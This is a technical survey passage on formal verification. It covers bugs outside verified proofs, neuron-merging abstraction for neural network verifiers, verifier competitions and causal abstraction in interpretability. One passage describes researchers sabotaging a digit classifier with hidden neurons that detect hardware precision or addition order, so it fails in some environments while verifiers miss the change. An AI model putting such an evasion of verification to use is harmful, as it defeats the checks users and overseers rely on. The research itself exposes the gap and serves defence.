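Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. The developers of Verdi and Chapar did not aim to prove liveness, so their proofs would not have guaranteed it even with a perfect shim layer. IronFleet's developers disputed one of the sixteen bugs. They agreed that their specification allowed a request to take effect twice, but did not think the property they had proved was supposed to exclude this.

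The study found no bugs in the protocols, although Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching and looked for protocol bugs specifically. Of 555 sampled bugs that users and developers reported for four unverified systems over one year, 12 were in the protocols. The researchers caution against a direct comparison because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. Still, the bugs the study found clustered at the boundary of what the proofs covered, and a 2026 case followed the same pattern.

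lean-zip is a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. A central theorem states that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent ran the program about 105 million times on altered inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. The agent did find a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files, and a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the software every Lean program depends on.

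To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. The computer does this addition modulo 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. It then read a file into them as if there were room for all n. A malicious archive of 156 bytes could trigger the fault. The theorem about compression was true, but it describes mathematical functions, and the proof assumed that the runtime computes them correctly. The release notes of 14 April list a fix (Lean, 2026).

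A proof can also show that code matches a wrong specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One program, for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The specification contained the same mistake, so every proof went through, and the program passed the published tests for the smallest version. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the error.

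A public dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library, concerned how to count such errors. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in a specification. Cryspen, which develops the library, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of the code is verified, and lists the tools that users have to trust. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, quotes Cryspen as saying that no bugs had so far been found in the verified code, and lists three in response. Two of these are in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard. Whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in verified code depends partly on definitions, but a user who relies on the library gets the wrong result either way.

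Faults in proof checkers are different, because the proof itself may be wrong. de Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. A second checker also accepted it, but only in an out-of-date version with an unrelated bug. Two independent checkers therefore protect better than one, provided that both are current. In September, Ilunga (2026) showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean marked an absurd proof as correct because of a fault in how it splits strings of text, which happens outside the core that checks proofs.

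### Can a proof ever reach the real system?

Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that better proofs cannot close the gap between a model and the world. A correctness proof relates a program to a specification, and both depend on a model of the world, but no proof relates that model to the world. One of his examples was an American early-warning station in Greenland, which in 1960 reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. A program can meet its specification and still raise such a false alarm if the model behind the specification leaves out the moon.

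James Fetzer argued more generally in 1988 that a proof can never guarantee how a machine behaves, however carefully someone checks it. He reasoned that a program's text is a mathematical object, so we can prove theorems about it, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can support a claim about what a physical process will do.

Verification researchers can accept most of this and still defend their method, because a proof shows that a claim holds if certain assumptions hold, and engineers can write those assumptions down and test them. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which uses machine-checked proofs to judge repairs to real software, says that its central claim "is not a proof". The claim assumes that the axioms are sound and that the verified version of a repair matches the code that actually runs. *SWE-Proof* tests both assumptions by running the code, by fuzzing and by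 hostile review, and publishes the evidence so that others can challenge it.

Proofs at a lower level can also require fewer assumptions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) verifies xv6, a small operating system, by reasoning about the bytes of the compiled program, so the proof doesn't assume that the compiler is correct. The proof takes about 1.6 million lines for 8,725 machine instructions. It still relies on the proof checker and on a model of the processor and the devices around it. Work on the proof uncovered a bug in that processor model and eleven in xv6. Proofs about neural networks that treat arithmetic as exact have a similar weakness, because real hardware rounds.

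The specification must still be trusted, however much else is verified. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents build verified checkers for other tools, concludes that its approach moves trust without removing it, and that nobody can prove a specification adequate. Specifications can be tested, though. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately introduces errors into an implementation and checks whether it still passes verification. On IronFleet, the tool produced versions that no longer removed duplicate requests but still passed, which exposed a gap in the specification without anyone having to find it by reading.

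Such tests only sample the possible cases, so the final claim about the machine is still empirical, as Fetzer concluded. But the proof greatly reduces what needs testing. A verified component can violate its claim only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it. In the three systems of the 2017 study, the faulty interface code totaled a few hundred lines, and a toolkit that tested only the unverified parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

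The toolkit missed the crash caused by running out of stack memory. The function that caused it came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory. Engineers can test the assumptions they have listed, but the list did not include the assumption that there would be enough stack memory.

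## How is a proof about a simplified network carried over to the original network?

To verify a trained neural network, we can use a network with fewer neurons as the abstraction. We compare the two networks' outputs rather than matching long runs step by step, because a network computes one output from each input and then stops. On every input, the small network's output must be at least as large as the original's.

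### The verification problem

In the simplest networks, numbers pass through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and applies an activation function. The examples here use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output neuron only adds.

The claim to prove is that the output is at most c for every input in a given region. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, turn this into a search for an input in the region whose output is above c. If no such input exists, the claim holds. If one does and the search finds it, anyone can check it by running the network on it.

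Claims about several outputs can be put in the same form by adding a few neurons to the network. Suppose a network gives scores y₁, y₂ and y₃, and y₂ should never exceed either of the others. We add the neurons t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and a new output z = t₁ + t₂. Then z is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃, so the claim becomes z ≤ 0. Robustness claims, which state that no small change to an input changes the network's answer, can take this form too.

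Testing cannot prove such a claim, because a region contains too many inputs to check. A verifier can reason by cases instead. Each ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs zero, and once we fix the case for every neuron, the network is a linear function that is easy to bound. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks and claims.

### Merging neurons

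Elboher and colleagues shrink the network by merging neurons that push the output in the same direction. They call a neuron "inc" if raising its value raises the output, and "dec" if lowering its value does. Many neurons in a trained network do both, because they feed some later neurons that raise the output and others that lower it.

The remedy is to split such a neuron into two copies with the same incoming weights, one with the positive outgoing weights and one with the negative ones. The procedure then works backwards from the output and splits each copy again, so that one part feeds only inc neurons and the other only dec neurons. Every hidden neuron then belongs to one of four classes, according to the sign of its outgoing weights and whether it is inc or dec. The new network computes the same function as the original, but can have up to four times as many neurons.

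Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and the same class. A merged inc neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights on each connection, and a merged dec neuron takes the smaller. In both cases, each outgoing weight is the sum of the two neurons' corresponding outgoing weights.

Suppose two inc neurons have values v₁ and v₂ and positive outgoing weights w₁ and w₂. The values they receive from the previous layer come from ReLUs and so are never negative, which means that raising the incoming weights cannot lower the sum. The merged neuron's value m is therefore at least as large as both v₁ and v₂, and (w₁ + w₂)m is at least w₁v₁ + w₂v₂. The next layer receives at least as much as before, and since these neurons feed only inc neurons, the final output cannot fall. The other three classes work the same way, with some of the inequalities reversed.

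Elboher and colleagues repeat this argument for each merge and conclude that the small network's output is never below the original's. So if the small network's output never exceeds c, neither does the original's. Merging all the neurons that can be merged leaves at most four in each hidden layer.

Merging neurons from different classes is unsafe. Suppose the output is h₁ − h₂. Merging h₁ and h₂ would add their outgoing weights, 1 and −1, to give zero, so the merged network would always output 0, even when h₁ is larger than h₂ and the true output is positive.

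### An example with two neurons

Suppose a network has inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(2a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + 3b), y = h₁ + h₂.

On these inputs both sums are at least zero, so y = 3a + 4b, which has a maximum of 7 at a = b = 1. Both neurons are inc, so the merged neuron takes the larger weight for each input, 2 for a and 3 for b. Its outgoing weight is 1 + 1 = 2. The small network outputs 2·ReLU(2a + 3b), which has a maximum of 10, also at a = b = 1.

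| Claim | Merged network | Original at a = b = 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 12 | True, since the output is at most 10 | Not needed | The claim holds of the original |
| y ≤ 8 | False at a = b = 1, where the output is 10 | 7 | The counterexample is spurious. After splitting, the output is at most 7 and the claim holds |
| y ≤ 6 | False at a = b = 1, where the output is 10 | 7 | The counterexample is real and the claim is false |

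The verifier might instead return a = 0.5 and b = 1 as a counterexample to y ≤ 6. The merged network outputs 8 there, but the original outputs only 5.5, so this counterexample is spurious even though the claim is false. The verifier then has to split the merged neuron and search again to find a real one.

Splitting the merged neuron brings back the whole network, so merging saves no work on the last two claims. In larger networks, the method can split off one neuron at a time. In an example from Elboher and colleagues, three neurons with two inputs have the incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). Merging all three gives the weights (4, −1). On the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. To score each original neuron, their rule multiplies its difference in value from the merged neuron by the difference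 in weight on each incoming connection, then takes the largest product. The scores are 9, 0 and 4, so the rule splits off the first neuron, which the merged neuron approximates worst.

Each split gives a network whose output lies between those of the coarser network and the original. The loop must end because there are only finitely many merges to undo. If the merging starts again from scratch, keeping more neurons does not guarantee a tighter network, because the new merging may group different neurons. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged networks to prove which parts of an input are enough to determine a network's answer. It guarantees that refinement gives a tighter network by merging only neurons that the coarser network had already merged.

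The argument for merging fails if the inputs can be negative. At a = −1 and b = 0.5, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.5. The original network outputs 0.5, but the merged network outputs 2·ReLU(−0.5) = 0. One repair is to rewrite the network in terms of a + 1, which is never negative if a is at least −1. This shift adds a constant to each neuron's sum, and the merged neuron takes the larger constant. The merged network then outputs 1, which is above the original's 0.5, as required.

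### Which claims the merged network does not support

This abstraction is weaker than the over-approximations of transition systems, which include every behaviour of the concrete system. At a = b = 1 the original network outputs 7, but the merged network's only output is 10, so the abstraction doesn't include the original's behaviour. If we treat the merged output as an upper bound and allow any output up to 10, the abstraction includes that behaviour but gives no lower bound on the output.

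The claims "at a = b = 1 the output is at least 9" and "some input gives an output of 9" are therefore true of the merged network but false of the original. To prove lower bounds, we can build another network that takes the smaller weights for inc neurons. In the example, this network computes 2·ReLU(a + b), which is never above y. If a and b are both at least 0.5, it outputs at least 2, so y is at least 2, although the true minimum is 3.5.

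Together, the two merged networks resemble a model with may-steps and must-steps. But the lower network is less useful for proving that an output exists, because we can usually run the original network on a promising input instead.

Most claims about hidden neurons also fail to transfer. The merged neuron reaches 5, while h₁ never exceeds 3 and h₂ never exceeds 4, so "some hidden neuron goes above 4.5" is true only of the merged network. Upper bounds do transfer. The merged neuron never exceeds 5, so neither h₁ nor h₂ does. A comparison such as "h₂ is larger than h₁ whenever b is more than half of a" cannot be stated about the merged network, because it has a single neuron in place of the two.

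The classes also depend on which output the proof is about. A neuron that raises one output may lower another, so a proof about a different output generally needs a different merged network.

### How much time merging saves

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, or up to 1,200 after the method splits them into classes. The experiment compared running an existing verifier, Marabou, on the method's small networks with running it on the original networks, with a limit of 20 hours for each problem.

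One set of problems tested properties of the advice, such as whether the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far away. Another tested robustness to small changes in the input.

| Problems | Number | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 90 | 35 | 58 | 63,671 seconds | 1,045 seconds |
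| Robustness | 900 | 893 | 805 | 15.07 seconds | 0.026 seconds |

The medians cover only problems that both methods solved, and they count the time Marabou spent on its searches. Merging made the median time about 60 times shorter for the advice properties and almost 600 times shorter for robustness. But the method solved 88 fewer robustness problems than Marabou did without merging, so a user who needs an answer to every problem can't rely on it alone.

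The networks that settled the advice problems had 385 neurons on average, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these larger networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. The networks that settled the robustness problems averaged 104 neurons.

Merging as far as possible and then refining was almost always faster than stopping once the small network violated the claim on some sample inputs. This was also a surprise, because stopping early had been expected to help.

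### Intervals and checkable proofs

In 2023, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff published a different way to merge neurons, which is part of the verification toolbox CORA. Their method computes a range for each neuron over the input region, removes neurons with similar ranges, and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything those neurons could have contributed. In the example, h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 4. Removing both leaves a network that always outputs the interval from 0 to 7, which proves y ≤ 8 without any splitting.

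This abstraction is an over-approximation in the full sense because its output is a set that contains the original's output, so it can also be used to prove lower bounds such as y ≥ 0. However, the ranges hold only for the input region used to compute them, and the interval no longer depends on a and b. If the output were h₁ − h₂, the interval would run from −4 to 3, although the true output, a − 2b, always lies between −2 and 1. Merging by maximum weights would keep h₁ and h₂ separate in that case and lose no precision.

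With either kind of merging, the user has to trust the program that does it. A verifier can justify a counterexample by printing the input, but a claim that no counterexample exists needs a proof that a separate program can check. Marabou can already produce such proofs for ordinary networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) extends proof production to networks that CORA has shrunk.

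The first part of their proof shows that the claim holds of the small network. They produce this part with Marabou, expressing each interval as a pair of inequalities or as an extra input confined to that interval. The second part shows that the small network's output always contains the original network's output. It starts from the original network, with every constant written as a zero-width interval, then goes through the layers in order, recording which neurons CORA removed and showing that the new interval covers their contribution.

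The checker needs only the original network, the claim and the small network, and it can build the intermediate networks itself. The check is sound whichever neurons CORA chooses, because a poor choice can only make the intervals too wide to prove the claim.

The length of a proof by case analysis can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a proof about a smaller network should be shorter. This is still an expectation, because the 2025 paper describes the scheme but leaves implementing and measuring it to future work.

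### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The leading tools mostly use another kind of abstraction, which keeps every neuron but simplifies its activation function. For example, if a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. The verifier replaces each ReLU with straight-line bounds like these, which a graphics processor can quickly pass through the whole network. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, where ReLU is exactly linear. This plays the same role as splitting a merged neuron.

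Tools of this kind performed best in the annual competition for neural network verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, the size of an image classifier called VGG-16, but the tools did not prove claims about all of them. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. Some image-generating networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that could vary, so a proof had to cover a much smaller region than it would for an image with thousands of varying pixels.

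The best tools can still fail to settle robustness problems for image classifiers of modest size. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 such problems from six networks that their developers had trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, 2,994 remained unsettled, including 14% of the problems for one network.

In a system that processes language, the verified network may be only a small part. In one competition benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the speaker is a robot. The proof covers the classifier on a box of these lists that the benchmark's designers built from rephrasings of one sentence. It shows that the classifier handles those rephrasings correctly, but a new rephrasing may fall outside the box.

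Some tools in the competition, such as SobolBox, do not offer full proofs. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports that the claim holds if the ones it finds satisfy it. The range it finds is an under-approximation, meaning it may miss some possible outputs, so its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In the two-neuron example, a search that tried no values of a or b above 0.9 would find a highest output of 6.3 and wrongly report that y ≤ 6.5.

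### Testing verifiers for false proofs

Even a verifier with a sound method may contain programming errors. In the competition, a proof can be disputed only with a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds one. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from 2023, when Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a set involving image-classifying transformers and no competing tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

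Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks with known counterexamples that are hard to find. The training rewarded a wrong answer on one chosen input near each example and correct answers on the other nearby inputs. They then discarded any example where a strong automated search found a violation. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Any proof of robustness for one of these examples must be false. In two networks they examined, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs that the network classified correctly, which helps explain why searches miss them.

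Three of the four verifiers tested produced false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The errors in the first two came from a shared library. For layers that average the values in a small moving window, the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different distance, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers fixed the fault, and both tools adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from its interaction with an external solver, but the cause remained unknown.

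Some of the benchmark's creators also develop α,β-CROWN, so they exposed a fault in their own tool. The benchmark has since become part of the competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that every problem in that year's version had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. Another benchmark tests for both false proofs and false counterexamples by encoding logical formulas as networks, half of which have a counterexample.

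A tool that passes these tests may still contain bugs, since most of the networks in the original benchmark exposed no bugs. In 2026 the competition's organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, and a new tool, Agate, had 955. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, so the total is weak evidence of how many of its proofs were false. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and is not in the list of errors.

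Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A checker would then catch a false proof even when nobody can find a counterexample.

### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers prove claims about a network that computes with real numbers, but the network that runs uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. In single precision, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on the order of operations. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

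One trained network can therefore compute several different functions, depending on the hardware, the software and even the number of inputs it processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order of addition may also change from one run to the next.

A careful verifier accounts for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which guarantees that its range contains the real-number network's output. The range can still miss the output of the network that runs. For example, if the verifier computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, no rounding occurs and its range contains only 1. If the machine instead computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ in double precision, it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ and outputs 0.

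*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this is a general problem. Bounds of this kind cover the machine's output if the verifier uses the same precision and order of addition as the machine. If the machine may add in any order, the bounds can miss a possible output. More elaborate methods for computing bounds have the same weakness, because they reduce to simple intervals for a sum of constants.

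To show that the gap matters, Szász and colleagues added neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits. These neurons detect the precision or the order of addition and make the network give wrong answers in some environments. A modified network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. With one of the modifications, accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same software and graphics processor when the network processed ten images at a time instead of one. None of the verifiers they tested detected the change that depended on precision or the hardest one that depended on order, but all of them detected the easiest of the order-dependent changes.

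These networks were deliberately sabotaged, which requires an attacker who can alter the network before verification and knows something about where it will run. The results show that a proof about the real-number network can't rule out such sabotage, but they don't show that ordinary trained networks often violate what a verifier has proved about them.

Szász and colleagues distinguish their attack from two earlier ones. Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different precision. The attack by Zombori and colleagues exploits numerical errors in the solver that some verifiers rely on, so it does not affect verifiers that only propagate bounds.

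A verifier can guard against rounding error by widening its range by the largest error that could occur. Standard limits on the error of a sum hold for every order of addition, because they depend only on the precision, the number of terms and their absolute values. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in double precision, the limit is about 4, so the widened range would contain both 0 and 1. In the two-neuron example the limit is below 10⁻¹⁴, negligible compared with the gap between the true maximum of 7 and the claimed bound of 8. But the allowance can grow from layer to layer, and in a deep network the range may become too wide to prove anything.

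Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the claim only if a small tolerance was allowed. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, since one tool could correctly prove the original claim while another received credit for refuting the relaxed one. In the 2026 competition, an input had to lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software. If the output met the conditions for a violation only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the result did not count against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

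Checkable proofs do not close this gap, because the theorem being checked is still about real numbers. A checker that uses exact arithmetic, as the 2025 scheme suggests, protects against the verifier's own rounding errors. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment in which a network runs. If the machine always adds in the same order, a verifier that matches its order, precision and rounding rules can cover every output the machine produces, but the proof holds only for that environment.

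## When does a simplified description of a network's internals support a claim about the network?

A merged network comes with a proof that its output is never below the original's. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network arrives at its answers, usually have no such proof for their simplified descriptions. They may pick out a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to produce some behaviour, or write a short algorithm and argue that the network carries it out. They then support the description with experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks. Whether a fact about a description holds of the network depends on the map between them and on what the experiments covered.

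### Causal abstraction

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A trained network is a causal model with one variable per neuron. An algorithm with three or four variables is also a causal model. Causal abstraction is the theory of when the small model correctly describes the large one. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019) developed it for causal models in general, and Atticus Geiger and his co-authors applied it to neural networks.

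The theory compares the two models under interventions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an intervention as setting some variables to fixed values while every other variable keeps its rule. If we hold one neuron at 0.5, for example, later neurons still follow their usual rules, using 0.5 as that neuron's value.

An abstraction map τ sends neuron values to values of the small model's variables, so it also turns an intervention on neurons into an intervention on variables. Let N be the network and M the small model, and let N[I ← i](x) stand for all the values in the network when it runs on input x with the neurons I held at i. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, count M as an abstraction of N if, for every input x and every intervention I ← i,

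τ(N[I ← i](x)) = M[τ(I ← i)](τ(x)).

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, let it finish running, and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the intervention, then run the small model. The equation has the same form as completeness in abstract interpretation.

### One test on the hierarchical equality task

Researchers cannot try every possible value of every neuron, and many of those values would never occur in the network, so they take values from another run. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the network on a base input but give some of its neurons the values they have on a source input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses such swaps to train a network until its internals follow a chosen causal model. Most other work uses them to test networks that are already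 trained.

A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "yes" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates the theory with a handcrafted network for this task, which has eight input neurons, three layers of eight neurons each and two output neurons. The corresponding algorithm computes two intermediate variables, L for whether w = x and R for whether y = z, and answers "yes" if L and R agree.

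| Run of the algorithm | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: circle, circle, star, moon | Yes | No | No |
| Source: square, cross, heart, heart | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with L taken from the source | No | No | Yes |

To test the network, we run it on the source and record the values of the neurons that the map assigns to L. We then run it on the base, overwrite those neurons with the recorded values and read the output. The network matches the algorithm if it outputs "yes". It outputs "no" for both inputs on their own, so it cannot pass by repeating either output.

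Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

accuracy = (swaps with the same answer) / (swaps tested).

With two possible answers, a network whose internals have nothing to do with the algorithm would score about 50% on a balanced set of tests. If the accuracy is 100% over all inputs and all swaps of L, R or both, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network for those swaps. Geiger and colleagues say that researchers rarely get an exact match in practice, so they use the accuracy to report how close the match is.

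### When the map is wrong

A failed swap counts against the algorithm only if the map assigned the right part of the network to each variable. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes a AND b for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b and h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b,

and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The answers are right for all four inputs. The obvious algorithm stores a in one variable and b in another and then combines them, and the obvious map assigns h₁ to a and h₂ to b.

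Let the base be a = 0, b = 1 and the source a = b = 1. If we swap in the source's value of a, the algorithm has a = b = 1 and answers "yes". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network answers "no". The algorithm and the network give the same answer for the other 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source for this variable, so the accuracy is about 94%.

The two hidden values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, one coordinate equals a and the other equals b, and every swap made in those coordinates agrees with the algorithm. The two neurons together hold a and b exactly, although neither neuron holds a or b by itself.

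Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search automates this step. It adjusts a rotation of a layer's values in small steps to make the swaps agree with a proposed algorithm. It found a rotation with 100% accuracy for L and R in a network trained on hierarchical equality.

The method also scored 100% on a language task, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the part of the model that seemed to hold this relation split into separate records of the two words. The equality network's record of L did not split into records of w and x. So a variable can score 100% even if the network stores only the information needed to compute it.

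### What an exact causal abstraction reflects

If the equation holds exactly for a stated set of inputs and every swap of L and R, then any claim about how those swaps affect the answer, such as "changing L while R stays the same reverses the answer", is true of the algorithm if and only if it is true of the network. This is called strong preservation. It covers universal, existential and mixed claims, but only for those inputs and swaps.

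Swaps set only neurons that the map assigns to a variable, and only to values that some input produces. An exact match under swaps therefore doesn't establish what happens if someone sets L's neurons to a value that no input produces, or alters a neuron outside the map.

Most published descriptions do not match the network exactly even within these limits, and their errors have no fixed direction. A merged network may err only upwards, and an over-approximation of a transition system may err only by allowing too much, but a circuit that agrees with its network on 97% of tests may both miss things the network does and predict things it doesn't do. Something missing from the description may therefore still be present in the network.

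### A rare token

Suppose a language model reads a sentence containing two statements, a and b, and answers whether both are true. If the sentence also contains a certain rare token t (a word or piece of a word), the model gives the opposite answer. A researcher who has never tested a sentence containing t describes the model as computing "a AND b".

| Token t | a AND b | Answer by the description | Answer by the network |
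|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | False | No | No |
| Absent | True | Yes | Yes |
| Present | False | No | Yes |
| Present | True | Yes | No |

The description passes every test on sentences without t. If t occurs in one sentence in a million, a random sample of 10,000 sentences has about a 1% chance of including it, and the researcher would need about three million for a 95% chance. Swaps do not help much, because the quirk shows up when the base sentence contains t. If only the source sentence contains t, the swap copies just the part of the network that holds a or b, so the network still behaves as described.

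The description is not an over-approximation, because "The network never answers yes when a is false" is true of the description and false of the network. It is not an under-approximation either, because "Some sentence that contains t gets the answer yes when both statements are true" is also true of the description and false of the network. The network sometimes uses t, though the researcher might infer that it never does because t does not appear in the description.

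The weaker description "a AND b if t is absent, and either answer if t is present" would be correct. This over-approximation supports the claim that the network never answers "yes" when a is false and t is absent. However, the researcher can write it only after learning about t. A description needs a proven limit on how much the parts it leaves out can change the answer if it is to cover quirks that nobody has found.

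### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

The rotation in the AND example is a modest kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require maps to be rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed in each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction, under swaps, of every network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

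1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all texts and all digital images can.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is true, with probability one, of transformers (the usual design for language models) whose weights are random real numbers.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the neurons produces that answer.
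4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The AND network illustrates the idea of the proof. A rival algorithm for the same task first computes S, whether a and b are equal, and answers "yes" if both a and S are true. This always gives the same answer as a AND b, but swapping S has different effects from swapping a or b. For example, suppose the base input is a = 1, b = 0 and the source input is a = b = 0. Both answers are "no", but replacing the base's S with the source's should change the base's answer to "yes". No rotation of the network's two hidden values makes all such swaps match the rival algorithm.

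An unrestricted map can make the network agree with the rival algorithm on every swap. We number the four inputs 0 to 3 and let the map translate the hidden state of input k into the pair (k, k). The first number can represent S because it identifies the input, which determines S. A swap produces a mixed pair such as (0, 2), with the first number from the source and the second from the base. No ordinary input produces a mixed pair, so we can choose which hidden state it translates back into. For (0, 2), we need a state that makes the network answer "yes", such as h₁ = h₂ = 2. There are twelve mixed pairs and infinitely many unused hidden states for each answer, so we can choose a suitable state for every pair and keep the map reversible.

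The general proof does the same layer by layer. Because the inputs can be listed, the hidden states the network produces from them occupy a negligible part of the available space, so enough states always remain for the mixed cases.

This is consistent with what exact abstractions reflect. This particular swap does change the answer to "yes", but because we chose the map to make it do so. The algorithm's logic is in the map, so the result contains no information about how the network computes its answer.

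### How well flexible maps do in practice

Proving that such maps exist does not show that anyone can find one. Sutter and colleagues tried to find them, using a small network with three layers of 16 neurons and the hierarchical equality task. They compared three kinds of map: the neurons as they are, a rotation, and a second, reversible neural network.

With rotations, the match to the algorithm with L and R was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier layers. With the reversible network as the map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only rotations might have drawn a conclusion from the difference between layers about where in the network the two variables are.

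They then used an untrained network with random weights, which could not determine whether the pairs matched. In the best of five runs, the most flexible maps still reached over 80% accuracy on swaps not used to find them, so the maps must have learned much of the task.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object, w, into a variable and does all the comparing afterwards. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees a perfect map if its assumptions hold. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map to only 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99% of those swaps right. With 1.28 million swaps, its accuracy never rose above 55%, so the map was probably too small to memorise what the proof requires.

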